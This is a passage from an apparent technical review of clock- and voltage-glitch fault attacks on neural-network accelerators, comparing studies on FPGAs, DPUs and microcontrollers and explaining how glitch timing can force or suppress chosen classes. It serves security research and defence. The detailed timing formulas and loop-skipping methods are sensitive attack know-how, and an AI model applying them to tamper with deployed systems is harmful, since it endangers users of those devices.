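Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, also used voltage drops on a shared FPGA, but their victim was much larger. It was HPIPE, an accelerator running MobileNet-V1 with 16-bit numbers on an Intel Stratix 10. It processed 1,652 images per second and correctly classified 71.7 per cent of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacker had a separate region of about the same size, filled with logic that changed state on almost every cycle. The attacker repeatedly stopped and restarted this logic's clock, which caused sudden changes in current.

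The team first tested these circuits on simple chains of inverters. The circuits caused timing violations at clock speeds that were safe according to the design software. Placing the attacker and victim in separate regions reduced the number of these violations but did not eliminate them.

HPIPE nevertheless lost no accuracy at 540 MHz, its rated maximum. The team then raised the clock frequency to find its limit. HPIPE could run 27 to 31 per cent faster without losing accuracy when it was not under attack, and 18 per cent faster under the strongest attack. Above these limits, accuracy fell rapidly, and the class scores were eventually almost unrelated to the correct ones.

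A frequency 31 per cent higher makes every clock cycle 24 per cent shorter:

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.31} \approx 0.24$$

By the same calculation, the accelerator under attack tolerated cycles 15 per cent shorter than rated. The attack therefore used up some of the spare time in each cycle, but not enough to cause harm at 540 MHz.

Boutros and colleagues attribute much of this tolerance to the network's ability to absorb errors. The design software had added an average safety margin of only 13 per cent to the inverter chains, less than the accelerator tolerated. They also found clock speeds at which the class scores changed but the accuracy did not, which is direct evidence that the network masks errors. However, their examples are between 680 and 710 MHz, close to the point where accuracy collapsed. At lower speeds, much of the tolerance may have come from spare time in the clock cycle. Safety margins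 differ between circuits, and ordinary data may seldom use the slowest path, as Chamberlin and colleagues observed in their small array.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) reports the same threshold for a different kind of attack, in which deliberate tampering makes multipliers slower over several years. Accuracy stays nearly constant while the added delay fits within the safety margin, then declines steadily, regardless of the network or the multiplier's bit width.

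### Why the outcomes differ

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Experiment | Networks | Cause of the timing violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chang and colleagues, no knowledge | Nine ImageNet classifiers on a DPU | Glitches in 10% of cycles | Over 98% misclassification on eight networks |
| Liu, Chang and Zhang, robust mode | Four ImageNet classifiers on a DPU | Glitches in 1.4% of cycles on average | Over 96.2% success on all four |
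| *DeepStrike* | LeNet-5, 8-bit | 4,500 voltage strikes in one layer | Accuracy down by 14 percentage points |
| Boutros and colleagues | MobileNet-V1, 16-bit | Voltage attack at the rated 540 MHz | No loss of accuracy |

Timing margin probably explains most of the difference between the first and last rows. The phase-shifted clock removes a fixed part of the cycle, while the slowdown from a voltage drop depends on the attacker's circuit, the power supply and the distance between the two regions. If the multiplexer worked as described above, the shortest cycles in the 2020 experiment were at least 25 per cent shorter than normal, slightly more than HPIPE tolerated even without an attack. The chips differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

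The network itself is a poor explanation for why MobileNet-V1 kept its accuracy under the voltage attack. MobileNet-V1 was also one of the nine networks on the DPU, and none of those withstood the attacker who knew the model and the pictures. HPIPE's predictions also collapsed once the clock was fast enough. MobileNet-V1 evidently cannot tolerate large numbers of timing errors, and it probably did not encounter that many at 540 MHz.

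The number of faults matters more for *DeepStrike*. Its strikes hit one layer at a time, and 4,500 of them last only 45 microseconds in total. Classifying digits into ten classes is also easier than classifying ImageNet images, so wrong values in a feature map are less likely to change the top prediction. LeNet-5 here used the hyperbolic tangent after its layers, which keeps every output between −1 and 1 and so limits the size of any error. ReLU has no upper limit, although 8-bit storage imposes one on the DPU.

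The effect of precision is harder to judge. HPIPE used 16-bit numbers and the others used 8-bit ones, but no experiment varied precision alone. Boutros and colleagues left that question to future work. In simulations by Maras and colleagues, 4-bit and 8-bit calculations failed almost equally often, which suggests that precision has little effect on how often timing errors occur. It could still affect how large they are.

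Under the voltage attack, HPIPE could not finish its 50,000 images above 650 or 680 MHz, depending on the attacker's circuit, because its control logic also began to fail. A glitch on the DSP clock alone does not disturb the control logic, so it can cause many more arithmetic errors before the accelerator stops working.

The accelerator's design determines whether an attacker can target a single layer. A DPU processes layers one after another, so an attacker can select a layer by timing the glitch. HPIPE has separate hardware for each layer and processes several images at once. Each image takes 1.99 ms, but a new result appears every 0.6 ms, so a voltage drop at any moment would reach several layers and about three images.

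### Later experiments

Later work has confirmed the mechanism of the 2020 attack but has not repeated its main measurement. In 2024, Ordoñez and Yang glitched a DPU running three of the same networks, ResNet50, Inception v1 and MobileNet v2, and all three lost accuracy. However, they used single short glitches and did not test an intensity of 10 per cent. In 2025, Malik and colleagues aimed a single glitch at the final comparison of class scores on an FPGA, and Lee and colleagues attacked a microcontroller. Neither of these two experiments tests the original figures for convolutional layers, and none of the three studies repeats the test with changing viewpoints, so both sets of results still come from a single research group.

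The shared FPGAs assumed in *DeepStrike* and by Boutros and colleagues have been slow to become available. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) notes that Amazon still assigns each FPGA in its F1 and F2 cloud services to one customer at a time, so an attacker there cannot yet place a circuit beside another customer's accelerator.

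## Why some layers are more vulnerable than others

An early clock edge may change the network's prediction if it comes during one layer but not if it comes during another. The outcome depends on how much of the resulting error survives the remaining layers and how close the network was to predicting a different class. An error near the input passes through many layers that can spread, shrink or remove it, while an error in the last layer goes directly into the class scores.

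### How an error spreads and fades

Suppose a glitch corrupts one value in a feature map and the next layer is a convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel. The kernel covers the wrong value from nine positions, so the error reaches a 3 × 3 area of the next feature map, in every output channel. A second 3 × 3 convolution widens the area to 5 × 5, and $n$ of them widen it to $(2n+1) \times (2n+1)$. With 64 channels, one wrong value can affect 576 values after one layer and 1,600 after two, which is 0.8 per cent of the values in a 56 × 56 feature map. Kernels of 1 × 1, which ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 use in most of their layers, spread an error to other channels but not to other positions.

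The error tends to shrink along each path through the later layers. In the earlier rescaling example, a stored value of 9 became 127, an error of 118. If the next layer multiplies this value by an integer weight of 12, its sum is 1,416 too high, and dividing by 128 reduces the error to 11. Another weight of 12 in the following layer reduces it to 1, and after a third the error usually disappears in rounding.

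But the error also reaches each value in the 5 × 5 area by many routes. There are 576 routes to the centre, through nine positions in each of 64 channels, and 64 to each corner. Some weights are positive and others negative, so many contributions cancel, but their sum can still be larger than the error on any single route.

The operations between convolutions can remove an error. ReLU does so if the correct sum and the wrong sum are both negative. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a group, such as 30 from 9, 30, 4 and 12. If an error raises the 9 to 25, the result is still 30, but if it raises the 9 to 127, the result changes to 127. In the original version of ResNet50, some 1 × 1 kernels move two pixels at a time and skip three quarters of the positions, so an error in one of those positions has no effect on later layers.

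Ordoñez and Yang attribute the resilience of convolutional layers mainly to ReLU and pooling, and point out that networks repeat the sequence of convolution, ReLU and pooling several times. This explanation is convincing for errors that lower a value, but large upward errors pass through both ReLU and max pooling. The repeated sequence also describes older networks such as VGG16 better than it describes ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, two of the three networks they tested. ResNet50 has a single max-pooling layer, near the input, and MobileNetV2 has none. Both average each channel of the last feature map over all its positions. This averaging and cancellation between routes probably do more to hide errors in these two networks. ResNet50 also has shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to the group's output, and an error can travel along these without being multiplied by the weights of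 the layers it skips.

Layer size also matters, because a glitch can corrupt a larger share of a smaller feature map. One faulty cycle on the largest DPU can corrupt up to 128 values, which is 0.02 per cent of the feature map in the first convolutional layer of ResNet50 (112 by 112 positions, 64 channels) but 0.5 per cent in a late layer (7 by 7 positions, 512 channels). A late error also has fewer layers left in which to fade. An early error has more room to spread, but on balance a single glitch should do more damage the closer it occurs to the output.

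### When the predicted class changes

Let $z_c$ be the logit of the correct class and $z_r$ the logit of a rival, and let the fault change them by $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$. The rival overtakes the correct class if

$$z_r + \Delta_r > z_c + \Delta_c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Delta_r - \Delta_c > z_c - z_r$$

The right-hand side is the original margin between the two classes. An error changes the prediction only if it raises another class's logit, relative to the correct class's logit, by more than this margin. An error that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect, however large it is.

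In a constructed example, the correct class has a logit of 20 and its closest rival 12, so the margin is 8. The network averages each channel of a 7 × 7 feature map and passes the averages to the fully connected layer, where one channel's average has a weight of −0.4 for the correct class and 0.9 for the rival. A fault raises values in this channel from 9 to 127.

| Fault | Change in the channel's average | Correct class | Rival | Rival's gain on the correct class | Prediction |
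|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 12 | 0 | Correct |
| One wrong value | 118 / 49 = 2.4 | 19.0 | 14.2 | 3.1 | Correct, the error is masked |
| Eight wrong values | 8 × 118 / 49 = 19.3 | 12.3 | 29.3 | 25.0 | Wrong |

The largest DPU processes eight positions together, so a single early clock edge could cause the second fault. The first fault would also have changed the prediction if the margin had been 2 instead of 8. Whether a network masks an error therefore depends on the image, and images classified by a small margin are the easiest to misclassify.

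The same calculation works on real measurements. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues fired electromagnetic pulses at a plug-in accelerator running a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. In one example, the correct digit had a probability of 0.98 and another digit 0.01. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin was $\ln(0.98/0.01)$, or about 4.6. After the fault, the correct digit had a probability of 0.24 and the other digit 0.34, so the other digit's logit was higher by about 0.35. The fault had therefore changed the difference between the logits by about 4.9, slightly more than the margin.

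Bhasin and colleagues observed a fault that changed many values in the output of the second convolutional layer, after ReLU, by 1.06 on average and 6.09 at most. Other faults altered about 300 values in the first convolutional layer, but only slightly, and the prediction stayed the same. In the first fully connected layer, some values jumped from between −1.5 and −2.9 to more than 2,000, and the network gave one wrong class a probability of 1.

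The errors became larger from one example to the next, as did the layer number, so these examples don't establish that vulnerability increases from layer to layer. The team also could not target a specific layer, because they fired bursts of 50 pulses at varying delays and the length of an inference varied from run to run. When they repeated trials at settings that had already worked, 21 per cent of attempts caused a misclassification, 32 per cent caused a system error and 47 per cent produced no successful fault.

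In the last layer, the margin is easy to exceed. If a glitch raises one of the 8-bit class scores to 127, that class wins unless another score is just as high. A fault that lowers a score matters only if it affects the correct class. On the largest DPU, an early clock edge affects up to 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 class scores at once, so the correct class would be among them for only about 1.6 per cent of images. This fits Ordoñez and Yang's results from glitching the last layer of ResNet50, where the scores changed in both directions but in most cases only large positive values altered the prediction.

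### One glitch at every stage of the inference

The best evidence on clock glitches comes from Ordoñez and Yang, who moved a single 4 ns glitch across the entire inference. They measured each accuracy on all 300 test pictures, including those the network would have misclassified without a glitch. In all three networks, accuracy was lowest when the glitch came near the end, during the final fully connected layer.

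The table combines these low points with their timing measurements. The share of inference time is the layer's duration divided by the total inference time. The fifth column gives the average number of glitches needed to hit the layer once, with one glitch per inference at a random moment.

| Network | Total inference | Final layer | Share of time | Random glitches per hit | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
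| MobileNetV2 | 2.825 ms | 33.4 µs | 1.18% | 84 | 15% |
| ResNet50 | 8.523 ms | 37.4 µs | 0.44% | 228 | 10% |
| InceptionV1 | 3.730 ms | 19.4 µs | 0.52% | 192 | 20% |

An attacker who cannot time the glitch will nearly always miss the final layer. On ResNet50, 157 inferences with one random glitch each give only a 50 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

The fully connected layer's place in the network explains its greater vulnerability better than its hardware does. Each of its outputs is a class score, so an error reaches the final comparison without passing through a ReLU, averaging or further weights. The DPU can execute the layer as a convolution on the same DSP slices as the other layers, so a weaker circuit cannot be the cause. An early clock edge also corrupts fewer values in this layer, at most 16 instead of 128.

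The sweep is an imperfect way to rank layers by vulnerability. With 300 images, an accuracy of 15 per cent is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the order of the three networks is less certain than the large drop in accuracy in each. The glitches also sampled only a small part of the inference. If the sweep of ResNet50 had used 3,000 offsets, they would have been almost 3 µs apart, and about 13 would have fallen in the final layer. Such a sweep could miss a very sensitive moment in a convolutional layer that lasted only a few nanoseconds. Ordoñez and Yang also give exact accuracies only for the lowest points, so it is hard to say how much safer the convolutional layers were.

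Their identification of the layer is better supported. As they delayed the glitch within this last stretch, the wrong predictions moved steadily through the list of classes. This is expected while the DPU is computing class scores in order, but there is no obvious reason for it to happen in an earlier convolutional layer.

### The case for vulnerable early layers

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction*, found the opposite pattern in one of their two networks. They ran both networks on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller and disturbed it with voltage glitches. The first network, which has no convolutional layers, classifies ten measurements from a quantum computer as one of 32 possible five-bit results.

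The table shows the most damaging glitch setting that an automated search found for each layer. The search tried each setting 96 times, three times for each of the 32 results.

| Layer | Pulses per attempt | Wrong results out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| First fully connected layer | 2 | 13 |
| First ReLU | 5 | 27 |
| Second fully connected layer | 5 | 5 |
| Second ReLU | 5 | 7 |
| Output layer | 5 | 4 |

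These counts compare the output with the true result, so they would include any input that the network misclassifies without a glitch. The differences between 4, 5 and 7 are too small to mean much. The two early layers stand out, and a separate test on a single input supports this. In that test, the network gave the correct result about 74 per cent of the time without a glitch. The best glitch settings for the first two layers lowered this to 67 and 63 per cent, while the best for the other three left it at around 73.

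Etim and Szefer argue that the early layers are more vulnerable because they are wide and have long chains of MACs, which give a glitch more opportunities to cause errors. This explanation doesn't fit the network well. Each neuron in the first layer adds up only ten products, one for each measurement, and the most vulnerable stage was a ReLU, which performs no multiplications. They also suggest that softmax absorbs small errors in the output layer. But softmax preserves the order of the class scores, so it cannot correct a prediction once an error has given the wrong class the highest score.

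The type of fault may be a better explanation. A microcontroller computes the scores one after another, so a brief glitch in the output layer probably affects only one of the 32. If the glitch causes one multiplication to be skipped, the score changes by a single product, which will often be less than the margin. A wrong value in the first layer enters many later sums and can shift all 32 scores. On the DPU, an early clock edge affects up to 16 scores at once and can push some of them close to the maximum. The last layer may therefore be the most vulnerable only when errors are large. Etim and Szefer did not record which values changed, so their results cannot confirm this.

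Their second network, which is more relevant to convolution, has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. It chooses corrections for errors in a quantum computer. Etim and Szefer tested two existing trained versions, one for a simple type of noise, with 26 possible corrections, and one for a more general type, with 51. Without a glitch, neither version made any mistakes on the test inputs. The team then glitched the first convolutional layer or the output layer.

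| Version | Accuracy after a glitch in the first convolutional layer | Accuracy after a glitch in the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| 26 corrections | 23.08% | 38.46% |
| 51 corrections | 39.22% | 21.57% |

The convolutional layer was more vulnerable in one version and the output layer in the other, although both versions had the same architecture. The percentages correspond to 6 and 10 correct answers out of 26, and to 20 and 11 out of 51. Slightly better glitch settings for one layer might have reversed either comparison. Etim and Szefer acknowledge that their experiments do not explain the reversal.

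The researchers found a likely reason for the damage in the convolutional layer. After most successful glitches, the network returned correction 0, whatever the input. They reproduced this in software by writing infinite or undefined values into the first few positions of the layer's output, which made the network return correction 0 every time. An undefined value, known as NaN ("not a number"), makes every sum that contains it undefined. A program that looks for the highest score usually starts by selecting the first and changes its selection only when it finds a larger one. No number counts as larger than NaN, so such a program would keep its first selection, correction 0.

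This kind of error never fades, because multiplying NaN by a small weight or averaging it with correct values still gives NaN. It also cannot occur in a network that computes with 8-bit integers, where a single wrong value is at most 127. The sensitivity of this first layer may therefore be a poor guide to that of quantized image classifiers. Hommes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Breier and others in which 8-bit integers withstood single electromagnetic faults better than floating-point numbers did.

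Etim and Szefer also mention that a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so one fault could corrupt many outputs. This is true if the fault changes a weight that the program goes on using. A wrong running sum affects only one output of the layer, and a program that reloads the weight for the next position would recover immediately. Etim and Szefer expect early, wide layers to be vulnerable on FPGAs as well, but they did not test this.

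Incomplete searches can also exaggerate how vulnerable early layers are compared with later ones. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* describes a voltage-glitch sweep of a small neural network in which most of the successful glitches came between roughly 1,200 and 2,200 clock cycles into the inference. The sweep covered only about the first 4,000 of 32,182 cycles, or 12 per cent. This early stretch is therefore vulnerable, but the later layers might be equally or more vulnerable.

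### Fully connected layers that are not the last layer

In *DeepStrike*, voltage strikes on the second convolutional layer of a digit classifier did much more damage than the same number of strikes on the first fully connected layer. This result can be reconciled with the sweep on the DPU if being last matters more than being fully connected, since the classifier's first fully connected layer is followed by an activation function and a second fully connected layer. The effects of many strikes on one layer also add up, which cannot happen with a single glitch.

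According to Hommes and colleagues, a 2025 simulation study by Bhasin and others found that the fully connected layer might be the most vulnerable part of a network. This agrees with the DPU result, but in many classifiers the fully connected layers are also the last ones, so the effect of a layer's type is hard to separate from the effect of its position. A fair test would compare a fully connected layer and a convolutional layer at the same depth, with errors of the same size.

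*DeepLaser* (2018), which described the first practical attack on a neural network, recommended placing the fault as close to the output layer as possible, partly because an attacker who does not know the structure of the hidden layers cannot easily predict what a fault there will do. A meaningful fault was harder to achieve in softmax, so the simulated attack targeted the last hidden layer. The paper advised faulting at least three quarters of ReLU neurons. The laser fault forced a neuron's output to zero, which only removes information, so an attacker would plausibly need many such faults. A single error that greatly increased the output could have more effect.

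Simulations are useful because they can place the same error in every layer, which no glitch can do, but the simulated error may not resemble a real one. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) compared software and hardware faults in 14 ImageNet classifiers. In software, they forced one bit to 1 in the output of a randomly chosen layer. In hardware, they ran the networks on the DPU of a KV260 board and flipped bits in the FPGA's configuration memory. They injected 5,000 faults per network with each method and tested each fault on 500 images.

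About 81 per cent of the software faults in layer outputs left all 500 labels unchanged, although most of these changed the network's confidence. Hardware faults were more often completely harmless, because many configuration bits have no influence on the circuit. But among faults with a visible effect, the hardware faults were much worse, with about 90 per cent changing at least one label, compared with 25 per cent of such software faults. The software results also varied considerably between networks, while the hardware results looked similar for all 14.

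Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software tests alone can give a misleading picture of a network's resilience. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a flipped configuration bit changes the circuit until someone reloads the configuration, and so can corrupt every layer of every inference, whereas a clock glitch lasts a cycle or two. However, a glitch can corrupt up to 128 neighbouring values at once, which a simulation with one wrong bit does not reproduce either. Buccellato and colleagues leave open whether software tests might be adequate for faults that affect only data. Until someone compares simulated errors with measured clock-glitch errors, a ranking of layers from simulation remains a hypothesis about real accelerators.

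### Damage per glitch, per layer and per unit of effort

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. Vulnerability per glitch is the chance that a single glitch in a given layer changes the prediction. By this measure, the final layer is the most vulnerable known target on the DPU.

Vulnerability per layer also depends on how long the layer runs. If the glitch comes at a random moment, the overall chance of a changed prediction is

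$$P = \sum_{\ell} s_\ell \, v_\ell$$

where $s_\ell$ is the share of inference time that layer $\ell$ takes and $v_\ell$ is its vulnerability per glitch. Suppose a glitch in the final layer of ResNet50 changes 90 per cent of predictions. The layer takes 0.44 per cent of the time, so it contributes only 0.4 percentage points to $P$. The rest of the network contributes more than that as soon as one in 250 glitches there changes the prediction. For random faults, the convolutional layers could therefore cause most of the misclassifications even if each of them masks nearly every error. Experiments that fill a layer with faults, as *DeepStrike* did, also favour long layers, because more strikes fit into them.

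An attacker is more likely to care about effort, including finding the right moment, obtaining the signals needed for timing and the number of glitches. The search does not take very long for someone who owns a KV260 board. Testing 3,000 offsets with 300 images each would take 900,000 inferences, which ResNet50 would finish in a little over two hours at 8.5 ms per image, excluding the time to load images and change settings. After that, one glitch per inference is enough. An attacker who cannot synchronize with the inference gains little from the weakness of the final layer and has to glitch a large share of all cycles, as Liu, Chang and colleagues did in 2020.

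The search becomes harder if the time per inference varies. Bhasin and colleagues controlled the compute stick from a small computer whose operating system made the timing irregular, and their search took about ten million injections. They hoped to hit softmax but could not locate it, and the successful faults they analysed were in earlier layers. On such a device, how easily an attacker can hit a layer may matter more than how vulnerable that layer is.

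Successful clock-glitch attacks on a network's final steps are poor evidence that convolutional layers are safe, since few researchers have tried to change a prediction with a single clock glitch in a convolutional layer. Of the five clock-glitch attacks in the overview by Hommes and colleagues, only the 2020 attack targeted convolutional layers. The others targeted the final fully connected layer, softmax or the comparison of class scores, where a single well-timed fault can decide the label.

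## Steering the prediction to or away from a chosen class

A clock glitch in a convolutional layer may change the label, but the attacker can rarely predict the new one. Glitches in the last steps of an inference are easier to direct, because by then each class has its own score and the hardware handles the scores in a fixed order. Researchers have used this order to make a network choose from a group of 16 classes, stop it from choosing one particular class, and make it return the first class in the list.

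### Why errors in convolutional layers are hard to direct

Suppose a glitch in the last convolutional layer changes the average of each channel $j$ by $d_j$. The final fully connected layer multiplies these errors by its weights, so the logit of class $k$ changes by

$$\Delta_k = \sum_j w_{k,j}\, d_j$$

A fault shifts all the logits at once, and the class that gains most depends on the weights. An attacker who knows the weights could work out which errors would favour a certain class, but could not produce those errors on demand, because the glitch controls only the timing and length of a short clock cycle. The errors themselves depend on the values passing through the multipliers. Errors from an earlier layer also pass through the weights of later layers before reaching the logits.

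An attacker who has the exact input image and can repeat the inference could keep changing the glitch's timing until the target label appears. With 1,000 classes, that label may never appear, and a glitch that works on one image may produce a different label on the next.

*DeepLaser* drew the same distinction in 2018. A fault in a hidden layer can cause a misclassification, though not necessarily to the class the attacker wants, while a precise fault in the output layer could select the class. For example, if a score of 2.43 is stored as a floating-point number, flipping one bit of its exponent turns it into 622.08, and softmax would then give that class almost all the probability. *DeepLaser* proposed this attack but did not carry it out. A clock glitch cannot normally target a single bit, although one of Alkema's glitches happened to raise the score for the digit 5 by 131,072 (2¹⁷).

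Some convolutional faults lead to a predictable class. The LATCH attack achieves this by planting a backdoor in the network beforehand. In Etim and Szefer's floating-point network, undefined values caused the network to return correction 0.

### Three meanings of "targeted"

Hommes and colleagues use a stop sign to explain why the choice of class matters. A car that fails to recognise the sign is dangerous, but an attacker who can turn it into any chosen speed limit has more control. For a classifier of traffic signs, "targeted" could mean any of the following:

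- Forcing a chosen class: every sign becomes a speed limit of 80.
- Forcing a small group of classes: every sign becomes some speed limit, but the attacker cannot determine which.
- Suppressing a chosen class: stop signs get a different label, and all other signs keep their correct ones.

The success rates for these aims are not comparable because they are calculated over different images and have different baselines. The table assumes 1,000 classes with the same number of images in each.

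| Aim | What counts as a success | Rate without a glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Force one class | Any picture gets that label | About 0.1% |
| Force a group of 16 | Any picture gets one of the 16 labels | About 1.6% |
| Suppress one class | A picture of that class gets another label | The usual error rate for that class |

Some authors also use "targeted" to describe where the fault is injected. In their comparison of earlier attacks, Ordoñez and Yang call a Rowhammer attack targeted even though it reduced the network to random guessing, presumably because the attacker selects the bits to flip.

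### From glitch offset to a group of classes

The DPU computes the class scores of the final layer in order, up to 16 at a time. A glitch early in this layer therefore corrupts the scores of the first classes, and a later one those of later classes. Ordoñez and Yang express this as

$$\text{offset} = T_{\text{start}} + \frac{C_{\text{target}}}{C_{\text{total}}}\,(T_{\text{end}} - T_{\text{start}})$$

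where $C_{\text{target}}$ is the number of the wanted class, $C_{\text{total}}$ is the number of classes, and $T_{\text{start}}$ and $T_{\text{end}}$ are the times at which the layer begins and ends.

On the KV260 board, this layer of ResNet50 ran from 8.48526 to 8.52270 ms, or about 37 ns per class. In the usual ImageNet numbering, classes 160 to 175 are all hounds. For class 168, in the middle of this group, the formula gives an offset of 8.48526 + 0.168 × 0.03744 = 8.49155 ms. A glitch at that moment should make the network label most pictures as hounds, whatever they show.

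The attacker can time the glitch to target a group of 16 classes, but cannot choose a specific class within it, such as a particular breed. The DPU processes each group's 16 scores together for about 0.6 microseconds, and a glitch at any point in that time affects the same 16 classes. The affected classes therefore change with glitch timing in 63 steps, which look like a straight line when plotted over the full range. Within a group, the predicted class depends on which scores the errors happen to raise, and so partly on the image.

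Ordoñez and Yang give the range of affected classes as

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{C_{\text{target}}}{OCP} \right\rfloor,\; \left\lfloor \frac{C_{\text{target}}}{OCP} \right\rfloor + OCP\right)$$

where OCP is the output-channel parallelism and the brackets mean rounding down. For class 168 and an OCP of 16, this gives 10 to 26, which are mostly birds and do not include the target. The formula appears to lack a factor of OCP. Multiplying the rounded number by 16 gives a range from 160 up to, but not including, 176, as expected.

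This is probably a misprint, not a measurement error. The team counted an attack as successful when the prediction fell within this range. If they had used the range as printed, they would have counted only predictions among the first 80 or so classes, even for glitches near the end of the layer, and could hardly have found high success rates.

With a 20 ns glitch, the average success rate over three offsets was 81 per cent for InceptionV1, 93 per cent for ResNet50 and 92 per cent for MobileNetV2. The test used about 30,000 pictures, roughly 30 from each class. The rates include pictures that the network misclassifies even without a glitch, as well as those from the target class, which are too few to make much difference.

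Three offsets cover only three of the 63 groups, too few to demonstrate the arbitrary control claimed in the paper's title. Because the relation is linear, the other groups probably respond similarly, though perhaps not equally often. Hardware that computes fewer scores at a time would give the attacker a smaller group. However, when Ordoñez and Yang compared OCPs of 8, 12 and 16 on ResNet50, misclassification was most frequent at 16, so an attacker may have to accept less precision to succeed more often.

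A longer glitch also reduces control over the predicted class. With a 2-microsecond glitch, the two groups of wrong predictions are about 53 classes apart on ResNet50.

Selecting a group requires more accurate timing than just hitting the layer. The glitch must fall within a 0.6-microsecond window after a wait of 8.5 milliseconds, so the timing can be off by at most about 0.004 per cent in either direction.

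### Skipping a class in the final comparison

Malik and colleagues attacked argmax, the final comparison of class scores. Their network classified handwritten digits on an AMD Artix-7 FPGA, with a systolic array for the convolutions. They injected a single clock glitch while the hardware was comparing scores, which made the hardware skip the class they had chosen.

A sequential argmax stores the highest score so far in a register and compares each new score with it. Suppose the scores of four classes are 12, 31, 90 and 74. The register holds 12, then 31, then 90, which stays because 74 is lower, so the hardware returns class 2 (counting from 0). If a glitch prevents the register from storing 90, it still holds 31 when 74 arrives, so 74 replaces 31 and the hardware returns class 3.

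A clean skip always produces the class with the second-highest score. The attacker chooses which class to remove, but its replacement depends on the image and the network. For example, the network might classify a handwritten 4 as a 9, which a user could mistake for an ordinary error.

Skipping a class that would have lost the comparison anyway does not change the prediction, so other digits can still be classified correctly. This fits the finding of Malik and colleagues that their attack caused no additional misclassifications in other classes.

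They report a success rate of 80 to 87 per cent for the attacked class, and a fall in the model's accuracy from 94.7 per cent to between 7.7 and 14.7 per cent. These accuracies are too low to come from an attack on one digit if accuracy is measured over all ten. If a tenth of the pictures show the attacked digit and the others are unaffected, overall accuracy can fall by at most about ten percentage points. With a success rate of 87 per cent, it would fall by 8.7 points, to 86 per cent.

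The figures do make sense as the accuracy on pictures of the attacked digit:

$$94.7 - 87 = 7.7 \qquad\qquad 94.7 - 80 = 14.7$$

The exact match also suggests that the team calculated the success rate as a share of all pictures of the digit, including the 5.3 per cent that the network got wrong without a glitch. As a share of the pictures the network normally gets right, the rate would be about 84 to 92 per cent.

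### Making softmax return the first class

On microcontrollers, Fukuda and colleagues and later Lee and colleagues directed the prediction by ending a loop in softmax early. A typical softmax program works as follows:

```
for each class k:
    out[k] = 0
sum = 0
for each class k:
    out[k] = exp(score[k])
    sum = sum + out[k]
for each class k:
    out[k] = out[k] / sum
```

The glitch comes at the end of the first pass through the second loop, when the processor should jump back for the next class. If the processor skips the jump, only class 0 has a value, and `sum` contains the same value. The last loop divides the class value by `sum`, so class 0 gets a probability of exactly 1 and all other classes get 0. With scores of 1, 6 and 3, the correct probabilities are about 0.006, 0.947 and 0.047. After the skip they are 1, 0 and 0, and any other scores would give the same result.

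Exiting the loop in the first pass forces the prediction to a single class, but only the one that the program processes first. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a preprint, also tested a glitch in the fourth pass. Classes 0 to 3 kept their values and the network chose among them, so it misclassified every digit from 4 upwards. An exit just before the last class would suppress only that class. The attacker can therefore choose when the loop ends, but cannot force a class in the middle of the order.

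Fukuda and colleagues attacked an ATxmega128, an 8-bit microcontroller. Later papers summarize their result either as 11.2 per cent accuracy under attack or as 98.6 per cent misclassification to class 0. Both figures can be correct if about a tenth of the test images belonged to class 0, because those images would still be classified correctly, as would most of the images for which the glitch failed.

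Lee and colleagues used an STM32F303, which has a 32-bit Cortex-M4 core, and added an attack on networks that distinguish only two classes. Such networks often end with a single sigmoid, which turns a score $x$ into the probability $y = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. By skipping the instruction that changes the sign of $x$, the glitch produces

$$y' = \frac{1}{1+e^{x}} = 1 - y$$

A score of 3 normally gives a probability of 0.95, but the glitch changes this to 0.05, so the prediction flips. With only two classes, suppressing the correct class also forces the model to predict the other.

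The team tested a small fully connected network, called MLP in the table, and three types of convolutional network. The last column shows the accuracy that would remain if every glitch worked. For softmax, this is the share of pictures in class 0. For the sigmoid, it is the network's usual error rate, because flipping a wrong answer makes it right.

| Network and pictures | Function | Normal accuracy | Under attack | If every glitch worked |
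|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, ten digits | Softmax | 95.88% | 16.09% | 9.8% |
| InceptionNet, CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 91.66% | 10.61% | 10% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 88.38% | 10.92% | 10% |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 93.30% | 10.00% | 10% |
| MLP, digits 0 and 1 | Sigmoid | 100% | 1.20% | 0% |
| InceptionNet, dogs and cats | Sigmoid | 96.25% | 1.10% | 3.75% |
| ResNet, dogs and cats | Sigmoid | 91.00% | 4.40% | 9.00% |
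| VGGNet, dogs and cats | Sigmoid | 90.45% | 1.75% | 9.55% |

The softmax results for the convolutional networks are very close to the limit, which supports the claim that the attack works regardless of the layers before the softmax. The MLP was more resistant. Its accuracy on the digits 1 to 9 was still 7.77 per cent, and some glitches stopped the chip.

The results for dogs and cats are harder to explain, because the accuracy under attack is lower than it would be if the attack inverted every prediction. Crashes counted as wrong answers could lower it, but for InceptionNet and VGGNet they would have to affect well over half of the pictures that the network normally gets wrong. The figures would fit better if the accuracies under attack covered only pictures that the network normally classifies correctly. In that case, the attack would have failed on 1.1 to 4.4 per cent of them.

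The same fault can also succeed much more or less often depending on how accurately the glitch is timed. An and colleagues repeated the softmax attack on a convolutional network running on the same type of chip. When they used ordinary SAD matching to recognise the right moment in the power trace, the attack's precision was 66.81 per cent. Their slope-based version raised it to 96.92 per cent. Precision here presumably means the share of triggered glitches that had the intended effect.

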